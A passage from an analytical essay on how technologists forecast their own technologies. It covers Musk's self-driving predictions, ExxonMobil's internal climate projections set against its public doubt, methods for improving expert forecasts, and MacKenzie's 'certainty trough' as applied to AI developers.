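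A few of his forecasts did come true on time. Most of those were made only a few months ahead and concerned something Tesla could do by itself, such as starting to produce its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel. His largest errors were about his own product, but he was right that cars would be able to drive themselves. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

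Musk said he was 99% confident of his latest forecast (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). If it fails, his Brier score for it will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. Given his record, 99% is very hard to justify, even though Tesla now has driverless taxis in eight metropolitan areas and is much closer to that goal than it was in 2015.

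Nearly all the errors favored Tesla. The company has sold a "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016, and Ehsan notes that hopes of autonomy support much of its $1.68 trillion market value. Investors sued over some of the earlier forecasts, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting the argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery".

Musk may still have believed what he said. He has admitted to being "a little optimistic with time frames", and a sincere optimist would have made the same mistakes. But Tesla has been more careful when making operational commitments. In October 2026 its head of AI told investors that customers' own cars would drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027. Owners would have to put their cars into Tesla's taxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to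 Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Musk also grew more cautious within minutes of his 99% forecast, when a shareholder asked about buying a Cybercab.

### Private projections and public doubt at ExxonMobil

The effect of self-interest on forecasts is easiest to see where both private and public forecasts survive. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the projections that the oil company's scientists made in internal documents and scientific papers between 1977 and 2003. They compared these with the temperatures that followed and judged 63–83% of the projections accurate. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.20°C per decade, in line with academic and government projections at the time.

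In 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said publicly that projections of future climate were based on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. By then the company had been running its own climate models for well over a decade, and their projections were proving about right. ExxonMobil denies that it misled people about what it knew.

The ExxonMobil case is about a company's interest rather than an originator's judgment, since ExxonMobil did not invent the use of oil. Its scientists made the projections, and its executives made the speeches. The scientists forecast well, but their findings were distorted on the way to the public, even though some of the projections were in published papers that anyone could read. Musk's interest led him to make promises, while ExxonMobil's led it to raise doubts, much as the makers of leaded petrol had stressed the lack of proof that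 it did harm.

An outsider who sees only public statements can't tell an honest error from a convenient one. Internal plans are more informative, because a company that deceives itself in its plans will lose money.

### What builders do not control

Even an unbiased engineer may forecast badly, because the future of a technology depends on what other people do with it. In his forecast for 2027, Musk said he would be "shocked" if Tesla's self-driving software did not work everywhere, but conceded that its availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). Each country has its own rules for driverless cars, and insurers and courts have yet to settle who pays when one crashes. Tesla's knowledge of cameras and neural networks does not help it predict what regulators, insurers and courts will decide.

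AI's effect on employment also depends on more than what AI can do. Altman and Amodei know how well their models perform office tasks, but not how employers will reorganise the work or how much more of it customers will want.

Savage and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Strategy to Improve Expert Technology Forecasts* that experts' forecasts of a technology's cost and performance are often seriously overconfident, with the true value too frequently falling outside the range the experts gave. As a remedy, they proposed working in rounds and combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the political, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than those who were not.

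When experts' ranges have been too narrow, widening them helps correct the error. But a wider range is not necessarily a better forecast, since a range that covers almost every possible price will be right without being useful. The pilot could not show whether the briefed forecasters were more accurate.

Another approach is to ask technical experts only about the technology. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* explains that experts are poor at forecasting the cost of new energy technologies but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts for these two ratings, then used the cost history of similar technologies to estimate how fast the cost would fall. They tested the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, whose costs are already known, and the projected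 ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. The method uses the inside view to assess the design and the outside view to forecast the cost. Its accuracy is still unproven for technologies whose costs are not yet known.

### What originators know

Originators can be subject to these causes of error and still have real knowledge. They see results before anyone else, as the Wright brothers did with their gliders in 1902 and OpenAI did with its Astra models. They may also have measurements that outsiders lack, as Gordon Moore did for chips. This advantage is greatest when they forecast what a technology will be able to do in the next year or two, and shrinks when they forecast further ahead or predict what other people will do.

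Closeness to the work can also make people less sure of their claims. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who designed the instruments and handled the test data knew how many assumptions lay behind each claim about accuracy. American test missiles, for instance, flew west across the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, where nobody could test them. Officials committed to the missiles who had not produced the data were much more confident. Opponents of the missile programme and supporters of bombers doubted the figures most.

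MacKenzie drew this as a curve, plotting uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge. Uncertainty starts fairly high among the makers, dips among the committed users and rises steeply among the critics. He called the dip the "certainty trough". He sketched the curve from interviews and did not measure anyone's uncertainty.

The certainty trough does not fit every case. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers in the 1990s and reported in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that some had become so attached to their models that they were slower to see the flaws than atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations. People who build a technology may also be its most committed users, which would put them in the trough, among those least uncertain about it.

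If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the most confident forecasts will come from executives, investors and enthusiastic customers, and the researchers who train and test the models will have more doubts. OpenAI's chief scientist gave the company's warning that its research dates were uncertain, which is a small sign of this pattern. But he is also a senior leader of the company, and nobody has yet compared the private forecasts of a frontier developer's researchers with its chief executive's public ones.
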